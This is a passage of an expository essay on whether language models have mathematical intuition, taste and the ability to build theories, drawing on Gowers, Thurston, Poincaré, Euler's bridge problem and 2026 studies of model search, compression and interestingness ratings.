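# Mathematical intuition, taste and theory building in language models

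## What problem solving, theory building, intuition and taste mean

Research mathematicians solve problems and build theories. Solving a problem means settling a question that someone has already stated, by a proof or a counterexample. Building a theory means introducing definitions, questions and frameworks that others reuse and that make later results easier to find or understand. Both rely on intuition and taste. Mathematical intuition is a sense, before there is a proof, of what is probably true and which approaches are promising. Mathematical taste is judgement about which questions, results and proofs are worth having. Language models are computer systems trained to predict text, and usually trained further with rewards for solving problems. During 2026 they settled many famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. Whether they have intuition or taste, or can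 build theories, is a separate question.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, called recent AI results in mathematics "extraordinarily impressive" and stressed that the models find hard proofs as well as counterexamples, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. Harriss and Stange (2026), however, ask in *Mathematical Illustration* what mathematicians would gain from a machine proof of a famous conjecture that a computer can verify but that gives nobody any insight. They raise this question in connection with the Leiden Declaration, a 2026 statement on mathematics and automation that thousands of mathematicians have signed. Its signatories hold that mathematics produces understanding, clarity and judgement as well as a body of results.

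### Problem solvers and theory builders

The distinction between problem solving and theory building is much older than language models. Gowers's essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, from around 1999, separated mathematicians whose main aim is to solve problems from those who care more about building and understanding theories. He offered two statements as a test: that the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, and that the point of understanding mathematics is to get better at solving problems. He thought most mathematicians would see truth in both, and many would lean towards one. The geometer Michael Atiyah told an interviewer in 1984 that he had practically never started out with any goal other than understanding. Paul Erdős posed an enormous number of problems and solved many others, but few people associate him as strongly with theory. Gowers was describing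 priorities, and he thought it ridiculous to suggest that anyone does only one kind of mathematics.

His purpose was to defend combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements, against colleagues who saw it as a heap of unrelated puzzles. His main example is a result of Erdős. Every pair among *N* points is joined by a line coloured red or blue. Ramsey's theorem guarantees that if *N* is large enough, some *k* of the points have all their joining lines in one colour, and *R(k)* is the smallest *N* for which this always happens. Erdős showed that *R(k)* is large by colouring the lines at random, rather than by designing a clever colouring. A given set of *k* points contains *k(k − 1)/2* lines, so the chance that they all match is 2 × 2^(−*k(k − 1)/2*). Multiplying this by the number of ways to choose *k* points out of *N* gives the expected number of single-coloured sets. When that number is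 below one, some colouring must have no such set. A short calculation shows that this happens at *N* = 2^(*k*/2), so *R(k)* is at least that big.

The theorem has few applications and is not difficult. Gowers says it is famous for the principle that if the best examples seem to have to be spread about evenly, one should choose an example at random. A student who knows this principle can immediately find exponentially many subsets of {1, …, *n*} any two of which differ in at least *n*/3 places, a problem that looks impossible without it. Gowers argued that such principles, many of them too vague to state as theorems, organise combinatorics as deep general theorems organise more abstract subjects. Anyone looking for theory building by people or machines would therefore miss a good deal by counting only new definitions and general theorems.

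In *Birds and Frogs*, the physicist and mathematician Freeman Dyson made a similar distinction between two kinds of mathematician. Birds fly high and delight in concepts that unify distant parts of mathematics, while frogs live in the mud and solve problems one at a time. Dyson counted himself a frog and thought it stupid to rank either above the other. He named two decisive events in twentieth-century mathematics: David Hilbert's list of twenty-three unsolved problems, from 1900, and the textbooks of the Bourbaki group, French mathematicians who from the 1930s set out to give the whole subject one framework. Hilbert was a bird who wrote his list for frogs, and almost all of his problems led to new ideas and fields. Dyson also believed that solving a great problem yields more than its answer. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had required a new field of ideas far wider than the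 theorem, and Dyson expected any proof of the Riemann hypothesis to deepen understanding of many areas too. Mathematicians have had a proof of the hypothesis to test this prediction against only since November 2026.

The geometer William Thurston, who proved many theorems himself, argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that the right question is how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He denied that theorems are the unit of progress. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computation to prove that four colours suffice for any map, and their proof caused a controversy. Thurston attributed the controversy to a wish to understand the proof, since few people seriously doubted the theorem. He compared the situation to that of people who print out the first 10,000 primes on their first computer and then discover that they did not want the list.

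Thurston supported the argument with his own career. As a young man he quickly proved dramatic theorems about foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers). Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to stay out because they thought he would soon settle its open questions. He thought there were still questions to work on. He blamed his papers, which recorded conclusions in a formidable style and assumed a background that few readers shared. He also blamed a system that rewards mathematicians with credit for theorems, since he had left little credit for others. Later, working on three-dimensional spaces, he tried to convey how he thought in lecture notes, which he sent to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. This is one man's recollection, and people leave fields for other reasons too, but it is an unusually direct account of how correct,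 important proofs can leave a subject with fewer people who understand it.

### The seven bridges of Königsberg

The Königsberg bridge problem illustrates the difference. In the eighteenth century, the city stood on two banks of a river and two islands, connected by seven bridges. The problem is whether a walker could cross every bridge exactly once.

The Königsberg bridge problem asks whether a walk can cross each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. One way to solve it is to go through every order of the bridges and check whether each bridge ends where the next begins. There are 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 orders, not counting the direction of each crossing. No order works, so the walk does not exist. This answer is correct, but it doesn't show whether such a walk exists in another town. Even adding an eighth bridge in Königsberg would raise the number of orders to 40,320, and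 the checking would have to start again.

In 1736, Leonhard Euler found a rule for walks that cross every bridge once. In modern terms, each piece of land is a point, or vertex, and each bridge is a line, or edge. Together they form a graph, and the degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there. If a walker crosses every bridge once, she uses two bridges each time she passes through a piece of land, one to arrive and one to leave. The bridges therefore pair off everywhere except where she starts and finishes, so at most two vertices can have an odd degree. In Königsberg the degrees are 5, 3, 3 and 3, so the walk is impossible because all four are odd.

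Conversely, if a graph is in one piece and has either no odd vertices or exactly two, the walk exists. You can find it by starting at an odd vertex, if there is one, and crossing unused bridges until you are stuck. By the same pairing argument, you can only get stuck at the other odd vertex, or back at the start if every degree is even. The bridges you missed now meet every vertex in even numbers, so they form closed loops, and since the graph is in one piece, you can splice each loop into the walk as a detour. Euler stated this half without proof, and Carl Hierholzer's proof was published in 1873.

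The concept of degree makes further questions easy to answer. For example, an eighth bridge would make the walk possible wherever the city put it, as long as it joined two different pieces of land, because it would turn two odd degrees even and leave two odd. In a letter translated in *An Historical Note*, Euler called the original puzzle "banal", but it caught his attention because geometry, algebra and the art of counting were all insufficient to solve it. He was pleased to report a rule for "any number of bridges in any arrangement".

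The example also lends some support to a commenter under the blog post *Mathematical Cultures* (2012), who doubted the whole distinction because good theories are built to solve problems. Euler did begin with a problem. Still, the list of 5,040 failures and the concept of degree are different products. Both answer the question about Königsberg, but only the concept applies to other problems. That difference is enough for the purpose here, whether or not mathematicians themselves fall into two types.

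### Intuition, beauty and taste

Before Euler could prove anything, he had to think of counting the bridges at each piece of land. Henri Poincaré gave the classic account of such moments in *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics* (1905). He argued that logic provides proof and is the only source of certainty, but it doesn't show which of the many valid steps from any starting point lead to the goal. To choose among them, the mathematician needs intuition, "a faculty which makes us see the end from afar". Similarly, a spectator at a chess match who knows only the rules can confirm that every move is legal but can't understand the game, because that requires knowing why the player chose one move over another. Poincaré did not consider intuition reliable, however. Earlier mathematicians would have found it obvious that every continuous curve has a tangent, but some continuous functions have no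 derivative.

A few years later, Poincaré's *L'Invention Mathématique* discussed where good mathematical ideas come from. Anybody can combine known mathematical objects in new ways, he wrote, but there are infinitely many combinations and most are of no interest, so "invention is discernment, choice." He described spending fifteen days trying to prove that a certain class of functions could not exist, then drinking black coffee one evening and establishing by morning that it did. Some time afterwards, as he stepped onto an omnibus, he realized that the transformations he had been using were those of non-Euclidean geometry. He was certain at once and checked it later. He proposed that the unconscious mind forms huge numbers of combinations, and that only those that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty reach consciousness. Beauty can select good combinations, he thought, because a harmonious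 arrangement lets the mind take in the whole and hints at a general law.

Poincaré called this only a hypothesis, and it rests mostly on introspection. He supported it by observing that when a sudden idea turned out to be false, it would almost always have been elegant had it been true. This suggests that a sense of beauty selects candidate ideas but doesn't guarantee that they are true.

He also concluded that no machine, however perfect, could do the work, because the rules that guide the choice are so delicate that mathematicians feel them but can hardly state them. That was a reasonable inference about machines that follow stated rules, but it is much weaker for a system that learns from examples, since nobody has to write the rules down for it.

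Others put beauty at the centre for different reasons. The English number theorist G. H. Hardy made it the first test of mathematics and tied it to seriousness, by which he meant the significance of the ideas that a theorem connects. By that standard, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is serious. Hardy saw nothing to appeal to a mathematician in the fact that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers, palindromes aside, that are multiples of their own reversals (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089). He admired surprise, inevitability and economy in a proof. He found the enumeration of cases one of the duller forms of argument, and that criticism fairly applies to going through the 5,040 orders.

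Taste can also protect mathematics from decline. In *The Mathematician*, von Neumann (1947) argued that mathematicians choose their topics and judge success mainly by aesthetic criteria, and do so far more freely than physicists, whose problems come from experiment. He had worked in both fields but admitted that he could not prove this. He thought the freedom was dangerous because a branch of mathematics far from its origins in experience may follow the line of least resistance, split into "a multitude of insignificant branches" and become a disorganised mass of detail. Neighbouring subjects with closer ties to experience can prevent this, as can people with exceptionally well-developed taste. Once the decline had begun, he thought the only remedy was to return to more or less empirical ideas. Systems that easily produce correct theorems make the line of least resistance much easier to follow,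 so who or what supplies the taste matters more now than it did in 1947.

### Four abilities that can come apart

The common terms each cover several abilities, and the evidence about machines is easier to interpret if four of them are kept separate. The first is judging which questions and results matter. The second is sensing which of many approaches is likely to succeed before working on it for a month. The third is writing proofs that explain, which is a matter of proof style, meaning how a correct proof is organised and presented. An explanatory proof succeeds when a reader learns why the result holds and can use the idea elsewhere. The fourth is creating reusable concepts, as Euler did in solving the Königsberg bridge problem, and it is the core of theory building.

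There is some reason to expect these four abilities to occur together. If Poincaré was right, mathematicians find results through the same sense of elegance that they use to judge which results are worth having. Some hard problems can also be solved only with new concepts, as Dyson said of Fermat's Last Theorem, so a strong enough problem solver would have to build theory to solve them.

Many mathematicians, though, have shown one of these abilities without another. Hilbert showed superb judgment of importance in choosing problems that he left to other people. Gowers spent many months failing to improve the upper bound on *R(k)*, which was then roughly 4^*k*, yet considered it one of the major problems of combinatorics. He thought that no clever trick made for this one problem was likely to work, so a solution would almost certainly bring a major new technique. He was right. In 2023 Marcelo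 Campos, Simon Griffiths, Robert Morris and Julian Sahasrabudhe brought the bound below 4^*k* with a new method. Thurston, by contrast, had a brilliant sense of how to prove results about foliations, but by his own account his papers on them explained too little. Concepts can also be valuable without any new theorem. Thurston's example was the word "manifold", which replaced a clumsy condition on ten determinants. He wrote that the new word may or may not have advanced the experts' insight, but it made that insight much easier to pass on.

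The abilities also differ in how soon people can judge their results. A referee can check a proof in weeks or months, and a computer can do it much faster, but the value of a concept may take a lifetime to become clear. Sophus Lie developed his theory of continuous groups in the nineteenth century. According to Dyson, it interested hardly anyone, and Lie died disappointed. Fifty years later it turned out to be the natural mathematical language of particle physics.

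Taste raises another difficulty because mathematicians' tastes differ. Gowers complained that the subjects that appeal to theory builders were much more fashionable than his own, and that people in them spoke of a "central core" of mathematics that left out combinatorics. He felt almost embarrassed to describe bounding *R(k)* as a major problem, knowing that many colleagues would see it as a puzzle. The Harvard number theorist Noam Elkies, quoted on the collaborative mathematics wiki nLab, thought that Harvard had rarely taught analytic number theory probably because its curriculum leaned towards theory building. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, Corfield (2007) found a different aesthetic on the analyst Terence Tao's blog from the one that readers of Corfield's blog largely admired.

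The sharpest dispute was over Thurston's work. In a 1993 article, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn used his geometrization theorem as a cautionary example. They called it a grand insight, but said that he never fully published the proof and that it became for many "a roadblock rather than an inspiration". Thurston replied that he had a complete proof, had put great effort into communicating it, and had found that topologists and analysts needed quite different explanations. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised his essay but did not change their position. They thought he had steered the discussion away from "truth in advertising" and from the purpose of proof in the written record. Because experts can disagree like this about whether a body of work helped its field, experiments on interestingness (how strongly people rate or single out a problem or result,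 used as a measurable stand-in for taste) have to settle whose ratings to use.

### How current systems do mathematics

A language model begins as a predictor of text. It is a neural network, a function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers run a vast body of writing through the network and adjust the numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word or word fragment that actually comes next. The writing includes textbooks, research papers and forum discussions, so the network learns a great deal of mathematical technique. It also picks up mathematicians' remarks about their subject, such as which problems they call deep and which proofs they call ugly. The model generates text one fragment at a time, each depending on everything before it.

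Developers then train the model further by reward. They give it a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a number, and let it write many attempts. They adjust the network to make the steps in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. After enough rounds, the model writes long stretches of working before it answers, trying an approach, testing it, dropping it and trying another. Because the program checks only the answer, an attempt that reaches the right number through forty pages of cases gets the same reward as one that reaches it through a single idea, unless the developers add another grader, such as a language-model judge (a second model instructed to rate a problem, result or proof).

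For hard problems, researchers usually run models inside a harness, which is code that calls one or more models repeatedly and combines or checks their answers. A harness might request twenty plans, give each one to a fresh copy of the model to work out in detail, have other copies look for errors, and use the surviving partial results in another round. The result then comes from the whole system, including the people who chose the problem and wrote the instructions. One has to ask how much of a successful approach came from other parts of that system, or from the number of attempts, before crediting the model with a sense of which approaches are promising.

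Some harnesses include a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is the best known. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and a small core program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. Lean cannot check that the formal statement means what its author intended. Harriss and Stange quote the signatories of the Leiden Declaration, who say the difficulty with formal proofs lies in translating between the computer's version of a concept and the human one.

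Proofs in Lean mostly build on Mathlib, its main shared library, which volunteers write and curate and which holds well over 200,000 theorems. Contributors spend much of their effort on definitions, because everything later depends on them. In 1994 Thurston, who then thought formal proofs mostly irrelevant to working mathematicians, pointed out that a good formal definition has to serve all the ways people will want to use the concept and anticipate extensions that nobody has made yet. Mathlib's most developed definition of a graph, for example, allows at most one edge between two vertices, so it can't directly represent the bridges of Königsberg, two of which ran from one island to the same bank. The formal proof in Mathlib's archive therefore makes every bridge a vertex of its own, with an edge to the land at each end. The bridges then all have degree 2, the four land masses keep their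 degrees of 5, 3, 3 and 3, and Euler's argument still works.

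## Arguments from how models are trained and how they search

Language models know a great deal of mathematics and work fast enough to make many failed attempts. Gowers (2026) guessed from these two facts, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, that models would do best on problems that can be solved by trying many fairly ordinary ideas until one works. He was writing a few days after OpenAI announced in August that it had solved ten major problems. He thought people might keep an advantage for a while on problems that can be solved only by digging deeper and deeper into them. Experts' reactions gave this guess some support. Many were amazed that a model had solved a problem, then studied the solution and decided that a specialist could have found it with the right small hint.

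He thinks the models may lack a "nose" for when they are making progress. One can picture the search for a proof as a tree. Each point in an argument offers several possible next steps, each of those leads to further choices, and the proof is far out on one branch. A mathematician with a good nose drops most branches without exploring them.

Gowers gave two reasons to doubt that models automatically develop a sense for which directions are promising as they get bigger. First, published proofs are tidy and hide the thinking that led to them, so the text a model learns from contains few examples of fruitful and unfruitful directions. Second, a solver that can fall back on wide knowledge and brute force has much less need than a person to prune its search ruthlessly. Its methods might be very inefficient by human standards without anyone noticing yet, because it works so fast. His own sessions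 with ChatGPT, in which approaches often sounded promising until he thought about them, added to his doubt.

He conceded that a nose might emerge from training, and that models might have one as good as ours within a year or two. He also admitted that human mathematicians learn little about how to do research from other people's papers, but acquire a nose anyway, mostly by doing mathematics.

### What pruning is worth

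Suppose a proof takes twelve steps and each step offers ten options. There are then 10^12 (a trillion) paths, and in the simplest case only one is the proof. A solver who can rule out seven of the ten options at every step has 3^12 (531,441) paths to check.

Speed is a poor substitute for pruning. If a solver with ten options at each step becomes a thousand times faster, it can check a thousand times as many paths in the same time. Without pruning, this lets it find proofs that are three steps longer, because 10^3 is 1,000. If it keeps three of the ten options at each step, it gains about six steps, because 3^6 is 729.

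A fast machine can look better at mathematics than a person on short proofs, so its lack of judgement might go unnoticed until the proofs get long. With the same numbers, a person who prunes to three options at each step has 81 paths to check for a four-step proof. A machine that tries all ten options has 10,000, but if it works a thousand times faster, it finishes them in the time the person needs for ten. At six steps the two are nearly level, and at twelve the machine takes almost 2,000 times as long as the person.

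A solver's sense of which steps are promising is sometimes wrong. If the right step survives each of the twelve cuts with probability 0.9, the search finds the proof with probability 0.9^12, or about 0.28. But a search takes so little compute that the solver can repeat it. If the mistakes are independent across runs, ten runs find the proof about 96% of the time and examine about five million paths in total, instead of a trillion. More runs don't help if the right step looks unpromising every time, as with a truly surprising proof, whose key step looked unpromising to everyone who had thought about the problem.

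Real proofs are more complicated than this, since steps differ in size, a theorem may have many proofs, and a good lemma can shorten everything after it. But the search still grows exponentially, which makes Gowers's suspicion testable. If models succeed mainly by trying many possibilities, a large increase in computing power should extend the arguments they can find by only a few steps, and the problems they solve should be those with fairly short proofs that use familiar ideas.

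Gowers proposed giving a carefully designed set of problems to models that are weaker than the latest ones and shielded to some extent from the mathematical literature, to see whether the problems they solve have anything in common. The shielding matters because an idea that seems to require deep thought may come from an existing paper.

He also said that a proof would convince him if it surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The problem is to find how many points one can choose from an *n*-dimensional grid, three points wide in every direction, with no three in a line (lines may wrap around the edges). The new bounds were far better than the old ones, the method was unlike anything he had thought of trying, and much more work followed as people learned how to use it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came three months after his post, is an obvious candidate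 to judge by this standard, though the last part, what other people do with its method, will take longer to judge.

### Learned estimates of progress

Game-playing programs already have something like an intuition for good moves. In Go, as in Poincaré's example of chess, knowing the rules is not enough to choose a good move. DeepMind's AlphaGo programs choose with neural networks. A policy network gives each possible move a probability, which the program uses to decide which moves to examine. A value network estimates from the position alone how likely the player is to win, so the program can judge where those moves lead without playing the game to the end. In *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, Bengio and Whitammer (2024) point out that AlphaGo eventually learned this by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate, and that people seem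 to find good paths while considering far fewer candidates than AlphaGo does.

DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, applies the same design to mathematics. As *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, its network reads the current state of a proof, proposes next steps with probabilities, and estimates how much work remains. An estimate near zero means that the proof is nearly finished. A large negative one means that there is a long way to go, or that the branch is a dead end. The search then weighs the network's first impression of each step against what it has found by exploring. The usual rule picks the branch with the highest score

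*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*),

where *Q* is the average value found in the branch so far, *P* is the probability that the policy gave it, *N* is the number of times the search has passed this point, *n* is the number of times it has taken this branch, and *c* sets how much it explores.

Suppose that *c* is 1, that values run from 0 to 1, and that the search has passed a point 100 times. It has taken the favourite step, with *P* = 0.6, 80 times and found an average value of 0.2. It has taken an unlikely step, with *P* = 0.1, four times and found an average value of 0.5. The favourite scores 0.2 + 0.6 × 10/81, about 0.27, and the unlikely step scores 0.5 + 0.1 × 10/5, which is 0.7. The search takes the unlikely step next because the favourite has led to poor results.

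All this answers Gowers's first reason well. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, but a model trained by reward produces huge numbers of its own, and the training favours the steps that led to success. That is much closer to learning by doing than to imitating. It answers the second reason less well, because a value estimate measures how likely this particular solver is to finish from a given point. For a solver that can check a million cases, a branch with a million dull cases really is promising, and nothing in the training favours a short conceptual argument instead. The estimates also depend on the problems used in training. A game of Go always has a result, but most attempts on a very hard open problem fail, which gives the network no success to learn from.

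Rewards for intermediate steps matter too. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a method that rewards individual steps and defines the value of a partial proof as the probability that it ends in a valid one. In its simplified model, this value rises with each error-free step and collapses permanently at the first error. This is a sensible way to teach a model to write proofs that Lean accepts. But a long series of valid steps can lead nowhere, and this kind of reward can't distinguish such a series from real progress, just as Poincaré's spectator can confirm that every move is legal without understanding the game.

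Models that work in ordinary mathematical prose usually have no separate value network, but they may contain similar estimates. *The Value Axis* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows program, reports that language models encode whether they are on the right track. Such a signal would count as a nose in Gowers's sense only if it were accurate on unsolved problems and changed what the model does next.

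*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) examined the working of three open-weight models on open-ended problems. The models tried several strategies, and at most 1% of responses contained a detectable loop, but they sometimes guessed or gave up early. In a problem about the volume of a knot, DeepSeek V4 Pro tried one combination of special-function values after another to see whether any gave the right number. It wrote that it was "going to fail", and it did. One correct prediction of failure is weak evidence of judgement, especially since the model also hinted that it was short of time when nobody had set a limit.

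*CrowdMath* (2026) tested something closer to a sense of progress by giving six frontier models the records of online discussions in which groups worked on open problems. The models could often predict how a discussion would continue, but they struggled to judge what each post contributed and frequently confused completed proofs with partial progress. This is evidence against a well-developed sense of progress in the models of June 2026, although judging other people's posts may be a different skill from guiding a model's own search.

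A better test would make a model predict which problems it can solve before it starts. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra had to name 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, each of which it thought it had at least an even chance of settling within two sessions. If its confidence is justified, it should settle at least half of them. Mathematicians are not a very demanding standard here, since they often spend years on problems with no end in sight. One could then compare the model's success rate on its own list with its success rate on conjectures drawn at random, as in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026). A much higher rate on its own list would mean that the model can tell in advance what it can solve.

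The instructions in the random-sample study also show how much judgement can come from the harness. Later runs receive notes from earlier attempts, including a statement of the remaining gap. The instructions are to isolate the smallest promising lemma, attack it directly, and carry on when the first approach fails. The model still has to decide which lemma is promising, but people decided that this was a good way to work.

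Gowers suggested changing the reward. During training, developers could reward a model for a solution but penalise it for exploring too many dead ends or for getting the answer from the literature. Every path the model explored would then count against its reward, restoring the incentive to prune that speed has taken away. If a model trained this way solved kinds of problems that equally capable models could not, those models probably lacked judgement. If it only solved the same problems with less computing power, then that saving is the main benefit of pruning, at least on the problems tested.

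### Paying for detours

A penalty on dead ends might hinder theory building, because a new concept often looks like a dead end until someone uses it. Aschieri argues in *What is creativity?* that training already has this fault, because a reward for solving an assigned problem counts against every detour. His example of a worthwhile detour is linear algebra. Leibniz and Cramer used grids of coefficients to solve systems of equations, but mathematicians did not begin to treat a matrix as an object in its own right until the mid-nineteenth century, and Peano did not turn Grassmann's coordinate-free theory of 1844 into the modern axioms until 1888. A model that spent 10,000 steps on definitions like these would get no reward for them, because they would bring the assigned problem no closer to a solution.

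Aschieri overstates the penalty for detours. When a program checks only the final answer, a successful attempt gets the same reward with or without a detour, even if the definitions it introduces would help with the next thousand problems.

He also raises an objection to his own view. Doctoral students have trained on ordinary problems too, and many have their first deep insights when they have years to work on one thing. Models that run for weeks or months might develop in the same way, though he thinks their limited memory could hold them back. He expects to know by the end of 2027. If models are then routinely solving very difficult problems but still creating no important concepts, he will conclude that they have reached a fundamental limit.

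### A good theory as compression

Training could reward theory building directly if someone could say what makes a theory good. Bengio and Whitammer proposed a measure that needs no human ratings. A body of theorems is a good summary of everything provable from a given set of axioms if it is short to write down and many of the provable statements can be derived from it in a few steps, at most *k*. A new theorem is useful to the extent that it improves the summary. An ugly variant of a known theorem is not worth including, because it is no shorter and no more helpful. Euler's rule for bridges scores far better than the list of 5,040 failed walks, since it is much shorter and many more facts can be derived from it in a few steps.

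Compression also gives a reason to invent definitions. The phrase "the number of edges that meet at this vertex" is nine words long, so using it 20 times takes 180 words. Defining the word "degree" takes about ten words, and using it 20 times takes 20 more. Bengio and Whitammer expect that a system trained to compress would create intermediate definitions on its own.

They also connect the measure with intuition. Someone who has learned a good body of theorems should be able to guess whether a new statement is provable before trying to prove it. Researchers could test a model's intuition by holding back part of Mathlib and checking how well the model predicts which statements are provable. On this view, one mark of a good theory is that people who learn it make good guesses about what is provable.

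Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, measured compression in Mathlib. For each of more than 460,000 entries, they replaced every reference to another entry with that entry's contents, repeating this until only Lean's basic terms were left. The expanded length roughly doubles with each layer of references, and the longest entry, in algebraic geometry, expands to about 10^104 terms. The typical length as written stays between about 50 and 120 tokens (the units into which Lean splits its text), whether an entry rests on a few layers or on 300.

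Writing 999,999 as a tally takes 999,999 strokes, but with separate symbols for ten, a hundred and so on up to a hundred thousand, it takes 54 symbols, nine of each kind. Aksenov and colleagues proved that a sparse but well-chosen set of names, such as the powers of ten, gives exponential savings like this for tallies, where order doesn't matter. For arbitrary strings, where order matters, a similarly sparse set shortens the hardest strings by no more than a constant factor. Mathlib shows the exponential pattern even though order matters in formal proofs. The researchers infer that the mathematics people value is a small and unusually compressible part of everything provable, and they suggest that programs exploring formal mathematics should stay where compression is possible.

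Compression alone can't replace taste, however. One Mathlib entry is seven tokens long and expands to 10^48 terms, but it is little more than an abbreviation, and its high compression ratio comes from the deep entries it refers to. Aksenov and colleagues regard the question of which entries are really responsible for the compression as a deep open problem. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, found that no single feature, including the ratio of proof length to statement length, predicts which theorems mathematicians single out as well as a combination of features does. Definitions are even harder to judge, because mathematicians value them for what they make possible later, and the form of a new definition does not predict how much it will be used.

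A defender of compression can reply that a program doesn't need to recognise a good definition at once. It could keep many definitions provisionally and discard those that later proofs don't use. Bengio and Whitammer themselves suggest that how often and in what ways a theorem gets used may be a good enough stand-in for the full measure, which takes too much computation. The compression view would gain support if a program rewarded only for compression arrived at concepts that mathematicians already prize, or at new ones that they adopted. It would lose support if the definitions with the best scores shortened formal proofs but gave people no new way to think.

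### The leap to new premises

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) denies that compression explains invention. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind and took part in its AlphaProof project, borrows a division of reasoning from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases and their results, and abduction explains a surprising result by supposing a new cause or rule. Zahavy holds that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but that their structure makes them incapable of abduction.

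Zahavy's case study is general relativity. When Einstein began to work on it in 1907, there was little evidence against Newton's theory of gravity. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate, and astronomers had attributed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, to an undiscovered planet. A system built to compress the data would have had almost no error to reduce. It might well have kept the extra planet, since curved space-time complicates the theory before simplifying it. Einstein found his premise, that acceleration is locally equivalent to gravity, by imagining what a person in free fall or in an accelerating box would feel. Zahavy thinks that a modern model could plausibly derive the theory if given the premises, but that to find them a machine would need a simulated physical world in which it could act.

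He limits this proposal to the physical sciences. He says every discipline needs the leap, but his only comment on mathematics is a closing remark that its counterpart to sense experience might lie in high-dimensional topology, or in goals such as generality or minimality. His case against compression is weaker in mathematics. Mathematicians have many signs that a concept is missing, such as long proofs that repeat the same manoeuvre, and a program can try to shorten them. His other point, that simplicity often becomes visible only in hindsight, applies equally to mathematics.

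Several critics doubt that the leap requires a body or a simulated one. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, cite Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that energy comes in units of *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency and *h* a constant. He did not reach this idea by imagining a sensation. Classical theory predicted infinite energy where experimenters had measured a finite amount, and physicists could not accept the contradiction. Balani and Panda agree with Zahavy that neither induction nor deduction could have produced the postulate. In their view, Planck's step required that being wrong have physical consequences.

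Others have looked for evidence that models can make the leap. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls Zahavy's limit debated because laboratory experiments have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses generated by an AI system called Co-Scientist. But a successful hypothesis may use only existing concepts. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides the leap into four steps and tests the first two, which are identifying the default way to complete the data and noticing when the constraints rule it out. Several models correctly abandoned the default and found an answer that fitted. However, the experimenters supplied the constraints, whereas finding them was much of Einstein's achievement.

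Gangloff (2026) applied the argument to mathematics three months before the work on interesting theorems. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* replaces the single leap with at least four. Some concepts turn a practice into an object, as Turing did when he formalised a clerk following a rulebook. Others come from science, as when Kolmogorov and Sinai adapted entropy from physics to distinguish dynamical systems that no known quantity could tell apart. A third group comes from stubborn problems. Galois, for example, attached a group of permutations to each polynomial and so explained why only some equations of the fifth degree have solutions in radicals. A fourth group connects distant fields that had no common language. Gangloff argues that current systems do well when someone has already fixed the kind of thing to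 look for, such as a set or a sequence with a given property, but can't come up with a new kind of thing, however long they search. Turing, for example, had no list of possible formalisations of computation to search through.

The argument depends on the premise that models only recombine known moves. Gangloff calls this a conjecture and bases it mostly on results up to August 2026. When AI systems chose for themselves what to search for, nearly everything notable they found was an example or a construction. The distinction between finding an example and inventing a concept is also less sharp than the argument requires. Gowers observes that mathematicians look for things to fit a purpose all the time, even when proving a general theorem. To show that every object with property P also has property Q, they may look for a third property that follows from P and implies Q. Euler's condition on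 odd degrees is one such property, since it follows from the existence of a walk and fails in Königsberg. Gangloff concedes that every new definition is built from existing terms, and suggests distinguishing real concepts from mere combinations of terms by their later history. A counterexample is usually long and serves one purpose, while a concept is short and leads to results that were out of reach before.

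Gangloff considers the objection that recombination only needs more computing power or better search to reach the missing abilities. He answers that more search covers one kind of candidate more thoroughly but adds no new kinds. He calls this a bet, which he would lose if a system proposed a new category of object whose consequences later proved its worth. That can take years to become clear, so one of the machine-written proofs of 2026 may already contain such an object that no one has recognised.

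## Experiments on whether models know what mathematicians find interesting

It may take years to learn whether a proof from 2026 contains a concept that other mathematicians will value, but experimenters can already answer the narrower question of whether models and people agree about what is interesting. One method is to have both rate the same problems. Ratings are direct, but they come from small groups answering a question that somebody else chose. Another method is to check whether a model would pick the same theorems that mathematicians have singled out by naming them, listing them or stating them at the front of a paper. The record of these choices is huge and comes from real decisions, but it leaves out the mathematicians' reasons.

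### Ratings of contest problems

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, collected ratings from 63 people with some college mathematics, recruited on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person thought about ten problems for at least a minute each, then rated how interesting and how difficult each was, from 0 to 100. Most of the problems came from American school contests, and the researchers wrote a variant of each. In one problem, Lucius counts backwards by sevens from 100, and the solver has to find his tenth number. In the variant, the solver has to find the fifth. Everyone also saw two control problems, one of them "What is 28 + 13?", and the researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who rated that sum above 90 for interest. Twelve language models from five developers rated the same 18 problems, usually 20 times each.

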